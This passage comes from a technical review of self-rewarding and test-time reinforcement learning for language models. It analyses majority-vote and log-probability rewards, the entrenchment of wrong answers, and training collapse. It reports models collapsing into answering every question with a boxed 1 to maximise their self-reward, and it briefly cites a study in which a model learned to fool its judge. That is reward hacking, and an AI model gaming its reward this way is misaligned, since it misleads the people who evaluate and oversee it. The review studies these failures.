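If η = 1, this is the stated rate. If η = 0.1 and β = 1, only about 6% of the shortfall disappears in each round. The proof also requires a stronger second assumption, that η never falls below some positive minimum. Progress in every round would not be enough, because the sequence 0.80, 0.85, 0.875, 0.8875 and so on rises forever but never passes 0.90.

Repeating the update moves all the weight onto the rollouts that end in the winning answer. Each of these gains the same factor, so they keep their original proportions to one another. On the question where A is right 60% of the time and B 90% of the time, 48% of all rollouts are initially correct and use A, and 18% are correct and use B. The vote drives accuracy to 100%, but B's share of the rollouts rises only from 20% to a limit of 27% (18 out of 66), so the model still mostly uses A.

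This result depends on updating the reference along with the model. In the two-strategy example with β = 1, if the reference were frozen at the original model, A would rise to 0.92 and stay there.

The theorem is a better guide to the direction of training than to its speed. The default runs had no KL penalty, so there was no β to put into the formula, and small gradient steps limited the movement instead. He and colleagues measured the speed by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The winning answers started with 7% to 15% of the rollouts and rose to 80% to 91% by step 20 and 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50. On one problem, p went from 12.7% to 99.8%, as if each step had multiplied the odds by about 1.18.

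The researchers also checked whether training could reach the optimum for a frozen set of rewards. The model wrote eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, and they then made 1,024 gradient updates without sampling again. Training reached the optimum, with the self-reward at its maximum of 1.0, but accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero.

### When the assumptions fail

He and colleagues use the law of large numbers to argue that the majority answer is stable: with enough rollouts, the most probable answer wins the vote, and training only strengthens its lead. The winner never changed in their check with 1,024 rollouts, but their default is eight. Small votes are much less predictable when two answers are close. If the answers have probabilities of 52% and 48%, the less common one wins a nine-rollout vote about 45% of the time.

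A lucky win also raises a strategy's odds in later rounds. In the two-strategy example, B wins 2% of nine-rollout votes at first. If it wins one, a full update with β = 1 lifts its weight to 0.40, which gives it a 28% chance of winning the next vote. Over repeated updates, about one run in 200 eventually settles on B instead of A. Chance wins like this can move the model to a correct minority answer, but they can also move it away from a correct answer that had a narrow majority.

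*PowerFlow* (2026) proves convergence without assuming a stable majority by replacing the result of each vote with the expected result over all possible samples. For every sample in which a less probable answer beats the most probable one, swapping their vote counts gives a sample that is more likely to occur. The most probable answer therefore has a higher expected reward than any other answer, so its lead grows in every round and its probability goes to 1.

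This proof requires full updates, a single most probable answer at the start and a non-zero probability for every possible answer. It also leaves out the randomness of the real votes that decide the rewards. Together with the numbers above, it means the average update always favours the answer that was most probable at the start, and only chance can favour another.

Chance can matter more when no vote ties the score to a particular answer. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, and had it rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9 without giving it any criteria. There were 60 runs, 30 for each of two wordings of the rating question. All of them started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings,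 one became a Party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated word salad. Zhong calls this a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices, but it shows that a self-reward loop can produce different results from the same starting model.

The research group Geodesic studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome. Its *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a simple simulation in which the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first.

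Effective learning can also fail. GRPO makes no update when all the rollouts in a group agree. At p = 0.99, about 92% of groups of eight are unanimous, so progress slows near the end and the model may stop a little short of certainty. Training on other questions can cause a more serious failure by lowering p, since the same parameters are used for every question. If p falls far enough, a different answer can become the majority, and the theorem no longer predicts which answer will win.

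### Sharpening towards the most probable response

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the more hopeful question of how a model can improve without any new information. They propose that a model may contain knowledge that ordinary sampling fails to bring out. The model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response can be very hard.

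Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response. Suppose a model begins a response with "First" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "First", it chooses between two continuations with equal probability, and after "Let" it always continues the same way. Greedy decoding picks "First" and ends with a response of probability 0.30, but the most probable response starts with "Let" and has probability 0.40. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response when that response's probability exceeds one half, and that it can fail below that.

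The general framework of Huang and colleagues allows many self-rewards, including a model that judges its own responses. Their theorems, however, use only the log-probability under the original, frozen model:

r(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the original model's most probable response a probability of at least 1 − δ, whether or not that response is correct.

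The difficulty of sharpening depends on coverage, the average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y* | x), where y* is the most probable response. If y* has a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, the coverage coefficient C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that learns by sampling responses and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples of the order of

C · log|Π| / ε²

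up to logarithmic factors. Π is the set of models that training could produce. For whole texts, C can be enormous. If each token of a 200-token response has a probability of 0.95, the response has a probability of about 1 in 28,500. Huang and colleagues also give weaker requirements for methods that may settle for a response nearly as probable as the best.

They then show that two methods succeed under suitable conditions. The first samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to imitate it. This method needs good coverage, and Π must contain a model that reproduces the best-of-N choices. The number of samples it needs matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/δ.

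The second method uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Putting the log-probability reward into the closed-form update gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

If A and B were single responses with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, β = 1 would square both probabilities, and B would fall to 0.06 after normalization. With β = 0.1, the exponent would be 11 and B would fall to about 0.0000002. The proof for this method also requires that Π contain the optimum, that there be a limit on how far any model in Π can move from the original, and that the most probable response have a clear margin over the runner-up. A variant that deliberately explores unusual responses can drop the coverage condition if the class of models has enough structure.

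All of this is useful only if the most probable response is a good one, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is a "tacit assumption". They offer some evidence for it. On the MATH dataset, Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, assigned noticeably higher log-probabilities to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat greedy decoding.

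*PowerFlow* shows a limit to the assumption. Its target is the same kind of sharpened distribution, π_base raised to a power, which was 4 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training the model directly towards this target made its responses shorter and shorter, and average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks fell to about zero. Short texts tend to be more probable than long ones, so the most probable text may be too short to be useful. A correction for length brought the average to 33.5%, and adding a penalty for badly formatted answers brought it to 34.3%. Changing the power to 2 or 6 made less than one point of difference. The model's high-probability region did contain good solutions, but only once the score no longer favoured short responses.

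### Does repetition overcome a poor start?

Huang and colleagues analyse a fixed reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* studies the case where the updated model supplies the next round's reward, r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x). The exponents then multiply from round to round. If A and B are again single responses and each round is a full update with β = 1, the odds of A over B go from 4 to 16, 256 and 65,536 over three updates, and B's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.06, 0.004 and 0.00002.

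Its measure of a poor start is the condition number κ₀, which has the same form as Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient: the average of 1 / π₀(y* | x), where π₀ is the initial model. A large κ₀ means that the model spreads its probability thinly. The paper proves that in a hard case, a single round of training on n samples fails on a fraction of prompts that is at least of the order of

√( κ₀ · log|Π| / n )

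Failure here means that the new model gives its own most probable response a probability of one half or less.

For T rounds, the paper proves an upper bound. With high probability, the fraction of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The bound assumes that the set of trainable models contains the optimum of the update and that the KL penalty is weak. The constant γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up across all prompts and rounds, and c is the lowest probability a favourite ever has. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows. The paper concludes that repeated self-reward overcomes poor initialisation and offers a "theoretical safeguard against model collapse", in which a flawed initial model would amplify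 its own biases.

The bound doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Because the definition of c covers every round, including round zero, 1/c is at least κ₀. Suppose the initial model's favourite has a probability of 0.01 on every prompt. Then √κ₀ is 10, and 1/√c is at least 10. Repeating the update removes √κ₀ from the bound, but 1/√c remains however many rounds follow, so the bound still depends on the poor start through c.

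The definition of failure matters even more, because under it a model that gives a wrong answer with 99% probability counts as a success. In the example with A and B, the condition number falls from 1.25 to 1.06 and then to 1.004, which the paper would describe as growing internal consistency, even though the model gets worse with each update if B is the better response.

### Why the theorems are compatible

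The optimistic and pessimistic theorems describe much the same movement but differ in the standard used to evaluate it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that a diffuse model can become confident, and He and colleagues prove that a model trained on its own votes becomes confident in the answer that was winning at the start. Raising probabilities to a power greater than one never changes their order, so full updates with a log-probability reward also keep the initially most probable answer in first place. Whether that helps depends on how often that answer was right, which can be determined by experiments on individual problems but not by any of these theorems.

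The one real difference between the two kinds of self-reward is that a vote sharpens the distribution over answers, while log-probability sharpens the distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model writes one stock solution with probability 0.10, and it ends in answer X. The other 0.90 is spread evenly over 300 different solutions that all end in answer Y. Rewarding the majority vote drives the probability of Y to 1. A log-probability reward with β = 1 squares the probability of every text, and X jumps from 10% to 79% in one update. Y loses its majority only because the single text for X is more probable than any single text for Y. This helps if the stock solution is correct and does harm if the model has memorised a bad one.

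He et al. extend their argument to other confidence scores, but only as a proof sketch. The extension applies only when more probable responses receive higher rewards. The probability of the whole response meets this condition, but the average log-probability per token may not. For example, a response of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each is more probable than one of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, but the longer response has the higher average. Self-certainty doesn't meet the condition either, and they say it needs a separate analysis.

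None of the convergence proofs covers a model that judges its responses against a stated criterion. Such a model could score a rare strategy above a common one, like the accurate judge that raised B to 0.83, or it could favor what it already tends to do, like the judge that added 0.4 to A. The closed-form update applies in both cases.

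## Does the procedure correct wrong answers or entrench them?

A majority vote picks a wrong answer either because the model's most likely answer is wrong (population-majority bias) or because a small sample happens to favor a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues derive a formula that separates these two errors and gives the effect of taking more samples.

### Two sources of error

They consider a question x with two possible answers and a vote among m rollouts, where m is odd so that there are no ties. Let ρ(x) be the probability that a single rollout is correct. B(x) is 1 if the population majority is wrong, meaning that ρ(x) is below one half, and 0 if it is right. V_m(x) is the probability that the vote disagrees with the population majority. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

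U_m(x) = B(x) + (1 − 2B(x)) · V_m(x)

If the population majority is right, this reduces to V_m, so the vote fails only when the sample is unlucky. If the population majority is wrong, it becomes 1 − V_m, so the vote succeeds only when the sample is unlucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, gives

V_m(x) ≤ exp( −2m · (ρ(x) − ½)² )

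Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. A vote among three rollouts is right if at least two of them are, and the probability of that is 3 · 0.4² · 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%. A vote among 15 needs at least eight correct rollouts and is right only 21% of the time. If the model were right 60% of the time, the same two votes would be right 65% and 79% of the time. The bound is loose for samples this small. With 15 rollouts it guarantees only that V is at most 0.74, while the actual value is 0.21. Guaranteeing a value below 0.05 takes 150 rollouts.

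Now let α be the share of questions on which the population majority is wrong, and suppose that ρ(x) is at least γ away from one half on every question. The average error rate of the vote is then within exp(−2mγ²) of α. Wang and colleagues use this to bound the loss of a model trained with DPO on pairs of responses that the vote has labelled:

true loss ≤ loss on the pseudo-labels + α + exp(−2mγ²) + G_N

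The last term, G_N, shrinks as the number of training pairs N grows, and the exponential term shrinks with more rollouts, but adding pairs or rollouts does not reduce α. The bound is an upper limit, so a large α allows a bad result but doesn't guarantee one. The bound also covers only one update from a fixed policy. Training changes the policy, so α can rise or fall between updates.

Restricting the example to two answers strongly affects the result. If the 60% of wrong rollouts were split evenly among six different answers, the correct answer would be the most common at 40%. A three-rollout vote with ties broken at random would then be right 47% of the time, and accuracy would approach 100% as the number of rollouts grew. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found on several benchmarks that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty.

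In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training, yet agreement among its rollouts climbed towards 100% while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. On 1,351 maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, standard majority-vote training cut the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what guessing would achieve.

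### Training on one question at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems, one at a time. Each problem got 100 epochs with eight rollouts per update. The reward was the average log-probability per token, so the experiment tests confidence scores and not the vote. The researchers tracked whether the model's greedy response and the highest-scoring of the eight rollouts were each correct.

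The greedy response went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more confident in the answer it already gave. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes benign consolidation, in which the model settles on the correct answer, from dangerous consolidation, in which a wrong answer becomes dominant.

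On the two problems that training corrected, the rollout the model scored highest was usually right even while its greedy response was wrong. On the problem that training spoiled, the highest-scoring rollout alternated between right and wrong. He and colleagues conclude that training on a problem amplifies the model's existing preference on that problem and rarely corrects it. However, training changed the outcome on only three of the 25 problems, so the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

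Amplification can still raise a benchmark score substantially. Suppose that on six of ten questions, the model's most common answer is right and appears in 60% of rollouts. On the other four, the most common answer is wrong, and the right one appears in 20% of rollouts. Average accuracy is 44%. If training makes the model always give the answer that was most common at the start, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model loses its 20% chance of getting each of the other four questions right. Under pure amplification, the final score can't exceed the share of questions on which the most common answer was right at the start.

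That ceiling allows a rough breakdown of the gain in the field's best-known result. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the initial votes produced the correct label for 37% of the questions, while individual responses were correct 12.9% of the time on average. After training, that average rose to 40.2%. Training the model to consistently give the answers it initially voted for would account for about 24 of the 27 points gained.

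On AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above its own initial 16-way vote. If training had only sharpened its answers to each question separately, the model could not have passed that vote, so updates on some questions must have changed the answers to others.

### Gains on questions outside the training set

He et al. looked for this effect using six MATH500 problems on which the model's highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong. They trained the model on each problem for 100 epochs, then checked its greedy responses to two problems outside the six. Both responses went from wrong to right, even though the training had reinforced mistakes on other problems.

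This result is weakened by the choice of test problems, which were the same two that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model already tended to be most confident in its correct responses to these problems, so any general push towards confident responses was likely to fix them. A fair count would also include problems where the model tends to be most confident in incorrect responses, because the same push might turn right answers into wrong ones.

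A larger experiment used DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each problem, then trained the model on 32 problems where a wrong answer won with more than 40% of the votes. Training used votes among eight rollouts. In a few early steps, one or two of these votes happened to match the true answer. After 100 steps none did, and agreement kept growing. Accuracy on AIME24 and AMC23 still rose.

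On the 32 training problems, the wrong answers became entrenched, and the improvement came entirely from other problems. He and colleagues argue that sharpening can carry over to unseen problems, and that it helps there if the model's confidence matches correctness, even when the training labels were wrong. They also suggest that training on so few problems changes the parameters only locally, leaving the model's general reasoning intact.

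Zuo and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on any one of their benchmarks substantially raised its greedy accuracy on the others too. Those runs used ordinary test questions, so some of the labels were right and some were wrong.

Wang and colleagues listed the MATH-500 problems that each model's initial vote had solved, then checked which of these the model still solved as training went on. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recovered about 90% of its list and lost the rest, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct recovered almost all of its list. Both models also solved some problems that their initial votes had got wrong.

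### Wrong labels with mostly correct rewards

Zuo and colleagues give a different reason why wrong labels might do limited harm. The reward depends only on whether a rollout matches the pseudo-label. If the true answer is 15 and the pseudo-label is 12, a rollout that ends in 9 receives 0, as it would if scored against the true answer, which they call a "lucky hit".

Suppose ten rollouts give the wrong answer 12 three times, the correct answer 15 once, and six other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 12, so three rollouts wrongly receive a reward of 1 and the correct one wrongly receives 0, but the other six rewards are right. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, 37% of the initial labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the base model's responses, so even a wrong label produced few wrong rewards. Later in training, label accuracy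 rarely passed 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the rollouts were wrong. If 13% of rollouts are correct, a program that gives every rollout a 0 assigns the right reward 87% of the time, but the model learns nothing from it. This also explains why weaker models may receive more accurate rewards, a result that Zuo and colleagues call counterintuitive. A weaker model gives more wrong answers, and 0 is the right reward for all of them.

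Reward accuracy also doesn't show whether an update favors the correct answer. In the example with ten rollouts, GRPO gives each of the three rollouts with the wrong answer 12 an advantage of +1.53. The other seven, including the one correct rollout, each get −0.65. The update therefore makes 12 more likely and the correct answer less likely, even though most of the rewards are right. *TRUER* (2026) also cautions that rewarding a wrong consensus may reinforce the model's existing errors.

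The protection fades as training continues. Once nine of ten rollouts end in 12, at least nine of the ten rewards are wrong.

The lucky-hit argument is more convincing as an explanation of what the model learns for other questions. Scattered wrong responses may share faults such as rambling, stopping early or leaving out the final answer. Penalising these responses could discourage such faults on all questions, even when the label is wrong. That would fit the gains from the 32 problems with wrong majorities, although neither group of researchers isolated this effect.

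### New ability, or familiarity with the task?

The shorter responses in Zuo and colleagues' experiments suggest that training can raise a score by fixing habits such as rambling, without making the model better at reasoning.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested where test-time training works. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of unlabelled test questions for 30 steps: MATH500; SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles; and the Operation part of KOR-Bench, which asks models to apply newly defined mathematical operations. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training.

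| Model | MATH500 | SynLogic | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 → 62.1 | 1.5 → 1.8 | 27.2 → 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 → 41.2 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 60.4 → 83.6 |

They explain the pattern by "model-task alignment", which they measure with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If c of n sampled responses to a question are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

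where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model with two correct responses out of 16 has a pass@8 of 77%, although a single response is right only 12.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that test-time training works where pass@k is already high, because the model can then be steered towards solutions that it sometimes finds.

Memorisation of test questions could also explain the gains. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, which suggests it had seen those problems before. It never did so on Operation, where its gain was larger. Memorisation may contribute to the maths results, but the procedure can raise scores without it.

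Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary training with several kinds of reward to find out how much the reward's content matters. They trained on separate problems, using maths for the maths tests and logic puzzles for the logic tests. The reward was random in one run, deliberately incorrect in another, and based only on the response's format in a third.

| Reward | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 |
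|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 |
| True answers | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 |
| Majority vote | 69.4 | 56.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 |
| Format only | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 |

Rewarding the majority answer raised Qwen's MATH500 score by 28.6 points. Rewarding format alone raised it by 14.5, so about half of the gain required no information about the answers. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 16.2, which makes the gains He and colleagues got from wrong majorities much less surprising, since they also used a Qwen model on maths.

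On Operation, the vote did only slightly better than random rewards and worse than incorrect rewards, so most of Qwen's improvement can't be evidence that the vote picked out the right answers. Rewards based on the true answers brought Qwen to 82.4%, well above its score with the vote.

The Llama results on MATH500 are better evidence for voting. Format rewards did not improve this model and random rewards made it worse, but voting raised its score by 5.2 points, compared with 6.1 for true answers. Its votes must therefore have carried information about which solutions were correct. But the model may already have had that information. In the test-time run, its average accuracy ended at 41.2%, below the 46.3% that a 16-way vote had scored before training, so sharpening alone could produce such a gain.

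Test-time training had few correct answers to reinforce on SynLogic, because a 16-way vote by Qwen was right on only 2.2% of the puzzles beforehand. Training with true answers on similar puzzles raised the model's accuracy from 1.5% to 42.6%, so it could learn the task, but not from its own votes. The comparison isn't exact, because the labelled run used a separate training set and the test-time run lasted only 30 steps. Still, voting on that separate training set reached only 2.8%.

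### One labelled example

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used the same kind of training as a measuring tool. They suspected that familiarity with the test explained much of the large improvement in reasoning that developers often report for fine-tuned models over their base models. Before testing, they trained every model the same way, with reinforcement learning on one labelled example followed by majority-vote training on the unlabelled benchmark.

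In the published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average. After the preparation, the gap almost disappeared, but models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead.

The same thing happened with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The base version reportedly scored 0.6% on MATH500, and the fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. A model can't learn that much competition maths from one labelled problem and its own votes, so the base model must already have had much of this ability when it scored 0.6%.

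Wang and Heckel conclude that many gains reported for fine-tuning come from familiarity, not better reasoning. But the gap might also have narrowed because majority-vote training taught the base models some of the reasoning skills that related models had learned from labelled data. Comparing the models can't distinguish between these explanations, since either would bring the scores together.

Wang and Heckel trained several models on 250 of the MATH500 problems and tested them on the other 250. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had learnt something that applied to the whole benchmark and had not just settled on answers to the questions they trained on.

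The labelled example was essential on an unfamiliar task. MIMIC-CDM is a benchmark of clinical cases in which the model must diagnose the patient from the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. When Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on its own votes, it answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. Majority-vote training worked when they first trained the model on one labelled case. After both stages, the smallest Gemma model they tested, with 1 billion parameters, rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B, a medical version, rose from 69.4% to 86%.

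On MATH500, by contrast, majority-vote training alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than the labelled example alone did, and combining the two worked best. Training can start from a model's own votes if the model already has a workable approach to the task. Otherwise, the votes may have so little connection to the question that the same answer wins on every question.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because test-time training also helps models that have already had extensive practice, such as DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B in the experiments by Zuo and colleagues. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, both heavily trained for reasoning, gained about 10 points each. These models could already follow the format and had room for responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Sharpening could still explain their gains, since even a well-trained model may give its best answer only some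 of the time.

### What changes with larger models

There is little evidence on the effect of model size. Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Zuo and colleagues tested models up to Qwen2.5-32B, which gained more than Qwen2.5-7B on all four of their benchmarks. They take this as a sign that larger models learn more because they vote more accurately.

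The starting scores complicate that reading. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored lower than the smaller one on AMC and MATH-500. It is unlikely to have been worse at maths, so these scores probably understated its ability. After training, it led by only 0.7 to 4.1 points across the benchmarks. Some of its larger gain probably came from becoming more familiar with the task.

Wang and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the MMLU-Pro maths questions. Standard majority-vote training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 28.6 points and the 3-billion-parameter model's by 7.6, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's by 3.7. The error formula predicts this pattern if larger models have fewer wrong majorities. But He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base when both trained on DAPO-17k, and suggest that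 larger models may be more sensitive to errors in the pseudo-labels. A larger model may therefore start with fewer wrong majorities but entrench them faster.

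## Why does it stay stable on a few problems and collapse on many?

Most of the successful runs described so far trained on a single benchmark of 30 to 500 questions. When researchers apply the same majority-vote reward to thousands of problems, accuracy rises at first, then falls while the self-reward keeps climbing. They call this late stage "collapse".

### Rise, then fall

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes. They used three sets of maths problems: DAPO (17,398), the MATH training set (12,000) and past AIME competitions (919). Each update covered 16 problems, with 32 rollouts for each. On held-out competition problems, the model at first improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. At its peak, it was roughly twice as accurate as the base model, whichever training set it used.

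On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, although training on true answers was still producing gains. At the same moment, the self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with a few unrelated tokens and a boxed 1.

This behaviour earns a perfect self-reward, since every rollout matches the majority if all of them end in 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a policy can maximize this reward while ignoring the question. They expect training to find such a policy when that is easier than learning to solve the problems.

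Accuracy began to fall before the model had seen any problem twice, since one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 updates at 16 problems each. The damage must therefore have spread from one problem to another through the parameters they share, rather than come from repeated training on the same problem.

The other two sets, MATH and AIME, looked safer, but run length explains part of the difference. On MATH, the collapse appeared only after more than two passes, or over 1,500 updates. The AIME run made ten passes but only about 570 updates, so it may have stopped too early to show a collapse. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on AIME.

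Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw the same pattern outside maths. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems. The model improved for a while, then collapsed towards a single output after 500 updates. In their experiments, voting helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining.

He et al. tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the training settings, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO. Nearly every setting ended in decline. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 updates. Splitting each batch into 64 separate updates, so that most of them used rewards from an outdated version of the model, caused collapse within 20 steps. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. These runs support the conclusion that ordinary tuning postpones the collapse of a small model without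 preventing it. They give less direct support to the researchers' broader suggestion that the limit is fundamental.

### Five rewards and how they fail

He and colleagues also compared five self-rewards on the same model and data, tuning each separately. How the model failed depended on what the reward measured.

Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the answers shorter and shorter, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding the average log-probability per token or low average entropy led the model to pad its responses with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and so improves the average.

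Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, which gives an average log-probability of −0.22. If the model then repeats a phrase for 300 tokens at 0.99 each, the average rises to −0.06, but the probability of the whole response falls about twentyfold. A reward based on whole-response probability would discourage the padding but also favour cutting the solution short.

Majority voting and self-certainty declined more gradually, and neither collapsed within one pass. A vote depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward shortening or padding the text before that answer. Self-certainty may be gentler, according to He and colleagues, because it compares each next-token distribution with a uniform one instead of directly raising the probability of the chosen tokens. In their experiments, it was also less sensitive to settings but improved the model less. Rahman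 and colleagues, however, found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried, so its stability may depend on the model or the training set-up.

### From 32 problems to 16,384

Larger datasets usually mean longer training, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes the collapse. He et al. separated them by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO for 600 updates each, with 32 problems per update and majority voting as the reward.

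| Problems in the set | Average visits to each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

They repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds. The runs on 32 problems never collapsed, and the runs on 512 always did. A model can therefore train on the same problem hundreds of times without collapsing, yet collapse after training on many problems only once or twice each.

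The 40-problem AMC23 run described at the start of the report fits this pattern. Training on about 17,000 DAPO problems produced the familiar rise and fall, but training on the 40 test problems did not, even though both runs used a batch size of 40.

After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This is consistent with the suggestion by He and colleagues that training on a small set changes the model only locally, but it doesn't prove it, since the larger divergence could have resulted from the collapse rather than caused it.

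Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler reason why training stays stable on small sets. When they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to nearly every problem. Rollouts that all agree produce no update, so training effectively stopped. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still vary, so the updates continue.

But the number of problems can't be the only factor. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, for three passes. That is as many updates as one pass through the full set, but the model didn't collapse. They got the same result whether they chose the easy problems by the model's true success rate or by the size of its majorities. The second method requires no answer key.

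Stability also depends on whether the labels change with the model. Training remained stable when Shafayat and colleagues took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels throughout. Rahman and colleagues replaced some true answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. On maths and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels corrupted this way, although Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong. Recomputed votes reward a model for answering 1 to every question as soon as its rollouts agree on that answer, whereas fixed labels don't, even when they are wrong.

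Small training sets do not always prevent collapse. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a small model's accuracy fell to zero on just 30 problems because almost all its majority answers were wrong from the start. When the reward comes from a judge, a small set may not help at all, since a trick that persuades the judge on a few prompts can work on many others. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that cutting the training set to 20% of its size made a model learn to fool its judge sooner.

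### The push from a single problem

The convergence proofs described earlier treat each problem separately. So does *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), which attributes collapse to cases where the most likely answer is wrong. That can't explain why problems with correct majorities end up with the answer 1, or why the number of problems matters.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation based on shared parameters. Some parameters affect all answers in the same direction, for example by making one number more likely on every problem. These parameters receive training signal from every problem, while a parameter that matters for only one problem receives signal only from that problem.

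The argument starts with one problem with two possible answers, plus and minus. Let p be the probability of plus, and let z = ln(p / (1 − p)) be its log-odds. The model samples three answers, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1. In the policy gradient, a rewarded plus raises z by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and a rewarded minus lowers it by an amount proportional to p. The change in z, averaged over the three samples, has four cases.

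| Sampled answers | Probability | Push on z | Probability × push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plus | p³ | 1 − p | p³(1 − p) |
| Two plus, one minus | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) | 2p²(1 − p)² |
| One plus, two minus | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p | −2p²(1 − p)² |
| Three minus | (1 − p)³ | −p | −p(1 − p)³ |

The two middle cases cancel. The average push, which Ding calls the drift, is therefore

F = p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

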